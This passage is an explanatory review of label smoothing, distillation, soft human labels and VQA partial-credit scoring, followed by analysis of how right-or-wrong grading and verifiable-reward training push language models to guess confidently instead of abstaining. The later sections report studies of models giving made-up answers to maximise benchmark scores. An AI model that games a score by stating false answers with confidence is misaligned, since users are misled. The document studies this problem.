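Label smoothing mixes a hard label with a uniform distribution over the classes. With K classes and a weight α on the uniform part, the labelled class has the target 1 - α + α/K and each other class has the target α/K. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) credits the method to Szegedy and co-authors, who used it to improve an image classifier's accuracy.

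With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. A softmax produces these probabilities when the labelled class's score exceeds every other score by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.51. Under hard labels the best gap is infinite, so margins keep growing after a network has fitted its training data. Soft targets stop this growth because the gradient of log loss with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. Once the network gives the labelled class a probability above 0.91, the gradient becomes positive and training lowers that class's score.

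The gap grows with the number of classes. With the same α, it is 2.9 for two classes and 9.1 for a thousand, although the target for the labelled class stays between 0.90 and 0.95.

Smoothing also changes the prediction that a perfectly trained model would make. If a class has the true probability η, its average smoothed target is (1 - α)η + α/K. For ten classes and α = 0.1 this gives:

| True probability | Best prediction with smoothing |
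|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.91 |

A model that learned these values exactly would be underconfident whenever its top class had a probability above 1/K. As with focal loss, this bias can improve calibration only by offsetting overconfidence from another source. If a ten-class network gets 99% of new pictures right at a confidence of 0.91, smoothing has left it 8 points underconfident. If it gets 80% right at that confidence, it is still overconfident, but less so than it would be at 0.99.

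If 10% of the labels are replaced with classes drawn at random, the frequency of each label follows the formula above, so the smoothed target gives the actual probability of each label. Smoothing clean labels has the same average effect as training on these corrupted ones. Müller and colleagues note this connection to DisturbLabel, a method that corrupts labels on purpose.

They measured the effect on calibration in three networks that were overconfident when trained on hard labels. The table gives the ECE.

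| Data | Network | Hard labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 56 layers | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% (α = 0.05) |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% (α = 0.1) |
| English to German | Transformer | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% (α = 0.1) |

Label smoothing improved calibration nearly as much as temperature scaling, though never more. It hardly changed accuracy, which rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. Combining the two methods did not help the translation model, since changing its temperature after smoothing made its calibration worse.

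Smoothing improved translations but made log loss worse. Müller and colleagues quote earlier results in which BLEU rose from 25.3 to 25.8 while perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, also rose, from 4.67 to 4.92. In their own tests, the model trained on hard labels had the lower log loss at every temperature they tried. A higher log loss is expected even when a model fits its smoothed targets perfectly. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and α = 0.1, such a model gives a token that is certain to come next a probability of only 0.90, which adds 0.105 to the log loss each time. Better calibration explained only part of the gain in BLEU, because temperature scaling improved the hard-label model's calibration but left its BLEU below the smoothed model's.

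Using a single constant for all examples is crude, and later methods try to refine it. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (Liu, Rony and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that label smoothing, focal loss and a direct penalty on confidence all approximate the same constraint, which pulls the gaps between scores towards zero. Fully satisfying that constraint would make every prediction uniform, so margin-based label smoothing penalises a gap only when it exceeds a chosen limit.

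With ten classes and a limit of 4.5 on the logit gap, a strong enough penalty caps confidence at 0.91, about the same as ordinary smoothing with α = 0.1. But if the true probability of the top class is 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally, the best gap is ln 21, or about 3.0, which is below the limit. The penalty is therefore zero and the best prediction stays at 0.7, whereas ordinary smoothing would lower it to 0.64.

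Liu and colleagues learn a separate penalty weight for each class, adjusting the weights on validation data during training. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the best accuracy and calibration on ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few examples, it had the best calibration and the second-best accuracy.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, or an average of several models, and too expensive to run for many users. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing is a special case in which the teacher gives every class the same probability whatever the input. A real teacher's probabilities vary with the input, which gives the student information that label smoothing cannot.

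*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, these might be reversed. The probabilities show which other digit each 2 resembles, but they are so small that they barely affect log loss.

Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's scores by a high temperature T, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 20, a 3 that was a millionth as likely as a 2 becomes half as likely, and a 7 that was a billionth as likely becomes about a third as likely. The student trains at the same high temperature and then runs at temperature 1.

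The softened probabilities are not meant to estimate how often a 2 is really a 3. If the student matches them exactly, the gaps between its scores are the same as the teacher's, so at a temperature of 1 it gives the teacher's original probabilities. An overconfident teacher will therefore tend to produce an overconfident student. At very high temperatures, distillation is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two models' scores, after subtracting each model's average score. The student's scores then have finite targets, as they do with squared error on raw scores, but the targets are the teacher's scores instead of 1 and -1.

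When the correct labels are available, the student can also train on them. Hinton and colleagues got the best results from a weighted average of the two losses, usually with much less weight on the loss for the correct labels.

On MNIST, a large network trained with randomly shifted digits and other safeguards against overfitting made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained on hard labels without these safeguards made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, even though it saw no shifted digits.

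In a second experiment, the researchers trained the student without any examples of the digit 3. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after they raised its built-in score for the class "3" by a constant. They chose that constant using the test set, which inflates the second figure but not the first. The student could only have learned about threes from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

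The same method worked for speech recognition, where the task is to classify short frames of sound. A single model trained on hard labels classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. An average of ten such models reached 61.1%, and a single student trained to match that average reached 60.8%. When Hinton and colleagues trained on only 3% of the data, hard labels gave 44.5% and soft targets gave 57.0%. That difference does not measure the benefit of soft targets alone, because the teacher had trained on all the data and its probabilities passed on information from the 97% that the student never saw.

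Smoothing the teacher's labels can remove the information that distillation needs. If the targets for all the wrong classes are 0.01, training pushes the teacher to treat a 2 that looks like a 3 in the same way as a 2 that looks like a 7. Müller and colleagues found that a smoothed teacher on MNIST had a lower error rate than an unsmoothed one (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had a higher error rate than the unsmoothed teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). Only the unsmoothed teacher was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so smoothing may not account for all of the difference.

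Their experiment on CIFAR-10 is cleaner. Label smoothing made the teacher more accurate, but students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of a teacher trained without smoothing did better than both groups.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the general conclusion, reporting that smoothing is compatible with distillation in image classification and machine translation and loses its effectiveness mainly when there are many classes or some are rare. It confirms that smoothing erases some differences between examples of the same class, but finds that the relations between classes survive. Müller and colleagues had not tested distillation in translation, where the teacher gets only about 80% of the training tokens right and a student may also copy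 its errors. The loss of information is therefore well supported, but how much it harms the student depends on the task.

### Labels from many people

In distillation, the teacher model's probabilities may misrepresent which classes resemble each other. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) make this objection in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* and take the probabilities from people instead. They asked 2,571 online workers to sort the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 for each picture. With 51 judgements, a share of 0.7 for one class has a standard error of about 0.06, so each target is a fairly rough estimate of how people would vote.

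They trained eight kinds of image network on 9,000 of these pictures at a time, using either the human distributions or the usual hard labels, and tested the networks on other images. The test set least like the training data contained animals and objects only loosely related to the training classes, such as zebras for "horse" and ibexes for "deer".

| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, human distributions | Log loss, hard labels | Log loss, human distributions |
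|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distant ImageNet classes | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two points, while log loss fell by 29% and 38%. The networks trained on human distributions were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Smoothing tends to lower every confidence by a similar amount, which would not have this effect.

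Peterson and colleagues then asked whether the benefit came from the human judgements or just from using soft labels. They took networks already trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them with several kinds of label. One alternative was mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. The table gives the log loss against the human distributions for two of the networks.

| Labels used for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet |
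|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| One human distribution per class | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| One human distribution per picture | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Hard labels drawn from each picture's distribution | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Training on each picture's own distribution did better than either kind of generic softening. The last two rows are close, as the theory predicts, because log loss depends only on the average target. Drawing a single class at random from the human votes gives the same average target as using the votes themselves, but with more noise.

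The networks trained on human label distributions did slightly worse on CIFAR-10's hard labels than those trained on hard labels, with a log loss of 0.21 against 0.20 for VGG and 0.17 against 0.14 for DenseNet. They were trained to predict what people will say, but hard labels score them on the official class. If 30% of people mistake a horse for a deer, a network that gives "horse" a probability of 0.7 matches the annotators but gives the correct class too little probability.

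Half a million judgements could instead have labelled half a million pictures once each, and the experiment did not test whether that would have helped more. The hard-label networks in the main comparison were trained on only 9,000 pictures, and the benefit of human distributions might be smaller with more data.

### Partial credit in visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture, such as "What colour is the couch?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected ten people's answers to each question. An answer gets full marks if at least three of them gave it, two thirds if two did and one third if only one did.

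The official score is slightly different. It leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the rule to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) gives the full formula. If two of the ten annotators gave an answer, eight of the ten groups include both and two include only one, so the answer's score is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

| People who gave the answer | Share of answers | Simple mark | Averaged mark |
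|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 0.4 or more | 1 | 1 |

These marks are not probabilities, and they do not add up to 1. If five people say "white", three say "off-white" and two say "tan", the averaged marks are 1, 0.9 and 0.6.

Contradictory answers can both get full marks. According to *Visual Question Answering* (2016), more than three annotators said "yes" and more than three said "no" for over 13% of the yes-or-no questions in the original dataset. Even when annotators split eight to two, the minority answer gets 0.67 under the simple rule. Agrawal and colleagues found that always answering "yes" scores 70.8% on yes-or-no questions, although only about 59% of the annotators' answers to them were "yes".

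Answers score much lower under this rule when a question allows many wordings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) reports that for 59% of "why" questions, no answer came from more than two annotators, so no answer can earn full marks. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, people who could see the picture averaged 21.5% on "why" questions and 95.7% on questions that began "Is the". The scoring program compares exact wording, so "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers. A low mark can therefore mean that an answer is wrong, or only that few people phrased it that way.

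### Training on the marks

The first VQA models used a softmax and treated only one answer as correct. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) instead used the marks as targets for log loss, and reported an advantage on a set of cartoon scenes with many ambiguous questions and synonyms. Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, used the same idea in the model that won that year's VQA competition. Their network has a separate sigmoid output for each of 3,129 possible answers, and log loss compares each output with that answer's mark.

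The model needs the separate outputs to report marks. Softmax outputs must add up to 1, so they cannot be 1, 0.9 and 0.6 for "white", "off-white" and "tan". If the model were trained on those marks with a softmax, its best outputs would be 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, which keep the order of the answers but not their marks.

To measure the benefit of soft marks, Teney and colleagues tested a stripped-down version of their network with different targets.

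| Target for each answer | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Its mark | 55.4% |
| 1 if the mark is above zero, otherwise 0 | 54.3% |
| 1 for full marks, otherwise 0 | 53.4% |
| Softmax with a single correct answer | 52.5% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most about 0.3 points, so the gains of one to two points from soft marks are probably real. They may arise partly because the training target matches the score used in the test. A model trained on the second kind of target learns the chance that at least one annotator gave each answer, and the answer with the highest chance does not necessarily have the highest expected mark.

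### From an expected mark to an answer

Log loss pushes each output toward the mean of its targets, so a well-trained VQA output estimates the expected mark for that answer. This is different from the probability that the answer is true or the probability that a person would give it, and the best answer by one of these three measures may not be the best by another.

Suppose a model sees many pictures of light brown couches and cannot tell the pictures apart. For half of them, eight of ten annotators say "tan" and two say "beige". For the other half, one says "tan", four say "beige" and the remaining five each say something different.

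| Answer | Average share of annotators | Average mark | Chance of full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tan" | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| "beige" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The model should output "beige" to earn the most marks and "tan" to match a randomly chosen person's answer, though neither column shows what colour the couch is. Because the outputs estimate marks, choosing the answer with the highest output is right for the first purpose.

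Calibration measured against marks has to be read in the same way. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) trains models that learn a range of plausible weights instead of a single set, and reports that they have a lower ECE than a standard model with recalibrated scores. The paper calculates ECE using the VQA mark as accuracy. By that measure, a model is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0.6 for answers that always earn 0.6, even though none of them earns full marks. If six people say "yes" and four say "no", both answers earn full marks, so a model could report 1 for both and be perfectly calibrated.

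An expected mark is also not always enough to decide whether to answer. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) let models abstain and trained a separate component to predict the mark of the chosen answer. They used the mark as the target because a label of right or wrong would ignore partly correct answers. One model could answer 6.8% of questions at 1% risk when its own highest probability decided whether it answered, and 15.6% when the component did. Risk here is the average mark lost, so 1% risk means an average mark of 0.99 rather than one wrong answer in a hundred. The component also had access to the model's internal representations of the picture and question, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the soft target.

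Whitehead and colleagues also propose a score that gives an answer its mark if the mark is above zero, subtracts a penalty c if the mark is zero, and gives nothing for abstaining. Consider two answers that both have an expected mark of 0.6. The first always earns 0.6, because two annotators always agree with it. The second earns full marks 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. With c = 10, the first has an expected score of 0.6 and the second has an expected score of 0.6 - 0.4 × 10 = -3.4, so the model should give the first answer and abstain on the second. A component trained only on marks predicts 0.6 for both. To tell them apart, it would also have to estimate the probability that the mark is zero, and the training target for that estimate is an ordinary hard label, zero or not.

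## Right-or-wrong grading and the reward for guessing

Most graders in language-model training and testing give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model therefore scores highest by always giving the answer most likely to be right, even if that answer has only a 1% chance of being right. Log loss, which language models first train on, is instead lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

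### From matching probabilities to earning marks

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the grader checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. The reward is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) describes this method as remarkably effective at improving accuracy in mathematics and coding.

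Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and three answers to them are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the model has learned those probabilities from log loss and samples its answer from them, it is right 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, compared with 50% if it always gives the first answer. Like the overlap score for soft targets, the expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely answer.

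Gradient descent on a softmax moves the model in that direction from the start. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's score is

(probability of giving the answer) × (its chance of being right - average reward).

For the model that matches the true probabilities, the slopes are 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the first answer, -0.024 for the second and -0.036 for the third. "I don't know" is never marked right, so its slope is negative whenever the model has some chance of saying it and some chance of earning a mark with another answer.

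The reward is also the same whether the model's answer is worded as a guess or a certainty, unless developers add a separate reward for stated confidence.

### False answers from error-free text

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none said it did not know. The researchers argue that such errors, often called hallucinations, begin in pretraining and persist because of how people grade models.

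Its first premise is that producing valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. Let V be the set of valid responses, E the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| their sizes. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a response as valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|. The test for this classifier is an equal mix of valid responses, drawn as they occur in the training text, and errors drawn uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

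generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate - |V|/|E| - δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted responses and the total that the training text gives them.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first kind is an error that the classifier accepts. The model generates each of these with probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes each with probability 1/(2|E|), so they are at least twice as common in generation as in the test. The second kind is a valid response that the classifier rejects. Suppose these have a total probability b in the training text. The model must then assign rejected responses a total probability within δ of b. It assigns each rejected valid response at most 1/|E|, so all of them together get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

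A birthday that the training text never mentions shows how tight the bound can be. If the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, none is above the classifier's threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which gives a misclassification rate of one half. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 1 - 1/364, almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

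A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors at all. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model no longer matches the training text, so its δ is large. The result therefore applies to models that fit their text well in this one respect, and later training can reduce that fit. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because δ is the size of the slope of log loss when the probabilities above the threshold are all scaled together. If that slope were not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues used the same kind of argument for calibration, but a small δ is a weaker condition because it concerns only one threshold.

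### Facts that appear once

The second premise is about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. According to the paper, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The share of facts seen once is an estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how often the next question will concern a fact not seen at all. If many facts have turned up only once so far, many others have probably not turned up yet. The training data carry no information about which answer is right for an unseen fact, so no classifier can separate the right answer from the alternatives. A model can still get the birthdays it saw once right. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that memorises every fact it has seen, guesses uniformly on the rest, and has an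 error rate close to the bound.

With N training examples, the full lower bound, which holds with probability at least 99%, is

share seen once - 2/|E| - (35 + 6 ln N)/√N - δ,

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For a share of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, this gives 18% with 100 million examples but less than 8% with one million.

In this simplified setting, each correct answer is an independent random draw, each fact has only one wording, and users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors where it fails. They also cite follow-up work by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted relationship.

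Rare facts do not explain every false answer. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear in many places. The paper attributes such errors to models that represent the task badly. Its clearest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot tell whether "lost it and was completely out of" began with "She" or "He", so on average it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

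### Benchmarks that reward a guess

The third premise is that right-or-wrong grading gives developers a reason to keep models that guess. For any beliefs about which answer is correct, at least one answer has some chance of earning a mark and abstaining earns nothing, so the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Only one of the ten, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, a made-up answer may score higher than an admission of uncertainty, because a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Models used as graders can make the problem worse because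 they sometimes accept long wrong answers.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrates the trade-off. The paper tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to answer every question.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
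| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are instructed to answer, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the plain questions it attempted. The instruction to answer raised its attempts by 62 percentage points but its right answers by only about 6, a success rate of about 9% on the extra attempts.

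### The threshold for answering

The classic remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p - (1 - p)L. This is above zero exactly when

p > t = L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

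The threshold is the same if wrong answers earn 0 and abstaining earns t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 - t turns this version into the first. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale, with 1 - t for a right answer, -t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score of answering is p - t. As that paper points out, the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that its estimate of p is accurate.

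Like the clinic's rule for treating patients, a penalty of this kind tests only one decision threshold. With t = 0.75, it makes no difference whether the model assigns its answer a probability of 0.76 or 0.99. When the model answers, it should still give the most likely answer with certainty.

Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. The right threshold for answering depends on the situation. A student can reasonably guess on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers but decline to guess the capacity of a lift. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess the threshold.

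### Four models under stated rules

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They tested each model with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. When the prompt did not mention the scoring ("plain" in the table), the safeguard reduced both errors and right answers. The figure after each arrow in the table is the score with the safeguard.

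| Model | Plain, penalty 0 | Plain, penalty 1 | Stated, penalty 0 | Stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. GPT-5 was wrong on 44% of the plain questions without the safeguard and on 14% with it. Its accuracy fell by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

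With the rule stated, the safeguard raised the score for every model at every penalty. But at a penalty of 1, it also raised scores when the prompt did not mention scoring, and GPT-5 gained more than it did with the rule stated. At a stated penalty of zero, the gain comes from a different procedure, because the model must always answer and so picks the better of its two responses instead of abstaining when they disagree. Stating the rule mostly helped the models without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score at penalty 1 from 0.05 to 0.18.

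The experiment also used thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four still had negative scores at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may instead have had reasonable estimates of their chances of being right but not applied the rule to them.

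### Whether models apply the threshold

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these explanations, using the same wording on smaller open models. The main experiment covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of their later training. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Yet with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

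Moon then supplied the missing information by showing each model its own earlier answer, stating the probability that it was right, and asking whether to give that answer. The decisions still barely changed with the threshold. Some of the models partly relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test doesn't isolate their ability to apply a rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to a stated probability, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points when the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.9.

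A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, recalibrated its probability for "yes" on labelled questions, and released the answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this method released 46% of answers, of which 71% were right, and did clearly better than the prompt with the "I abstain" line. At t = 0.75, the difference was too small to tell which did better. The method could do worse than abstaining every time when it was recalibrated on a different set of questions, so its performance depends on how well the two sets match.

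Training on the threshold had mixed results. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence undid its abstention too.

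The study used small models and short factual questions, and it has a single author. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, so they used the stated rule at least to some degree. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that scores on HLE and GPQA became negative as penalties increased, because models kept answering.

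### What happens with other payoffs

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs (+1 for a right answer, -1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining), and added five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected payoff of 2p - 1, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is above 0.7.

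On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions with a plain prompt, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. After each abstention, the model was asked for its best guess to see whether it should have answered. Judged this way, it withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right.

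This is an improvement, but it is still far from optimal under the announced payoffs. GPT-5 mini earned an average of about 0.34 per question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.37, and Llama 3 8B 0.21. Abstaining every time would have earned 0.40.

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt improved a measure of abstention quality by 28.7% over the strongest alternative, which releases the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence. That figure averages an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini, a 16% rise for Gemini and a 78% rise for Llama, so most of the gain comes from Llama, the weakest model.

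Their test of extreme payoffs is more revealing. It shows how little GPT-5 mini's choices depended on the threshold that the payoffs imply.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Implied threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / -1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / -1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / -100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / -1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |

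Multiplying the error penalty by 100 had almost no effect, but a large reward for abstaining had a clear effect. Even with that reward, the model kept answering questions where abstaining would have earned more than any answer could. Moon found that changing the size of the abstention reward made almost no difference, and suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all may matter more than the size of the reward.

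### Newer models and unequal errors

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several newer than those in the SimpleQA experiment. It gave every model the same hint about refusing, rather than varying a stated threshold, and assigned each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for error. Half of the questions have answers, and the other half call for a refusal, for example because they rest on a false premise. Language models set the penalties by comparing questions four at a time and picking those where an error would matter most and least.

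A right answer or a proper refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer to an answerable question loses L points, and refusing such a question loses 2. The model should answer when p is at least (L - 2)/(1 + L). With L = 9, this threshold is 0.7, compared with 0.9 when abstaining scores 0. The overall score ranges from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

| Model | Answerable questions right | Proper refusals | Overall score |
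|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 86.6% | 0.813 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved many more problems than GPT-5 but also answered many more questions that it should have refused. When Lei and colleagues turned reasoning on for four models, all four got more answerable questions right but properly refused fewer of the rest. For MiMo V2.5, proper refusals fell from 82% to 58%, and the overall score fell too. Greater capability therefore does not remove the tendency to answer too often, although this tendency probably does more harm on a benchmark where half the questions should be refused than it does in ordinary use.

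### How far benchmarks explain the guessing

The mathematics of grading is sound, but it shows only what would maximise a score. The conclusion that benchmarks make hallucinations persist also depends on developers choosing models largely by those scores. Kalai and colleagues state that developers effectively optimise scores throughout development, including in their choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but they do not measure this. Their experiment shows that a particular safeguard would look worse when judged by accuracy, but not that a developer rejected one for that reason.

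The claim is plausible, and some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, where they could have seen such decisions. But the available comparisons are not enough to confirm or refute it. GPT-5-mini, also an OpenAI model, left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, so low accuracy on such a benchmark does not always prevent a release. The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with selecting models for accuracy, but Google's Flash models changed towards fewer right answers and more proper refusals.

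Right-or-wrong training rewards are a more direct cause of guessing than leaderboards. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model's parameters to increase its score, whereas a leaderboard affects the model only through the people who read it. If the training reward gives nothing for abstaining, the incentive to guess will remain until developers change that reward, even if the leaderboards change.

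### Scoring the whole distribution

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that error penalties consider only the answer given, and ignore where the rest of the probability went. The proposed Distributional Correctness Score is

(P(right) - P(wrong)) × (1 - P("I don't know")),

where each P is the total probability the model gives to that kind of response. Optional weights on the first two terms move the threshold for answering away from one half.

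Suppose two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.40. One gives 0.59 to wrong answers and 0.01 to "I don't know", so it scores -0.19. The other gives 0.21 to wrong answers and 0.39 to "I don't know", and scores +0.12. Both would count as accurate, since the right answer is the most probable response for each.

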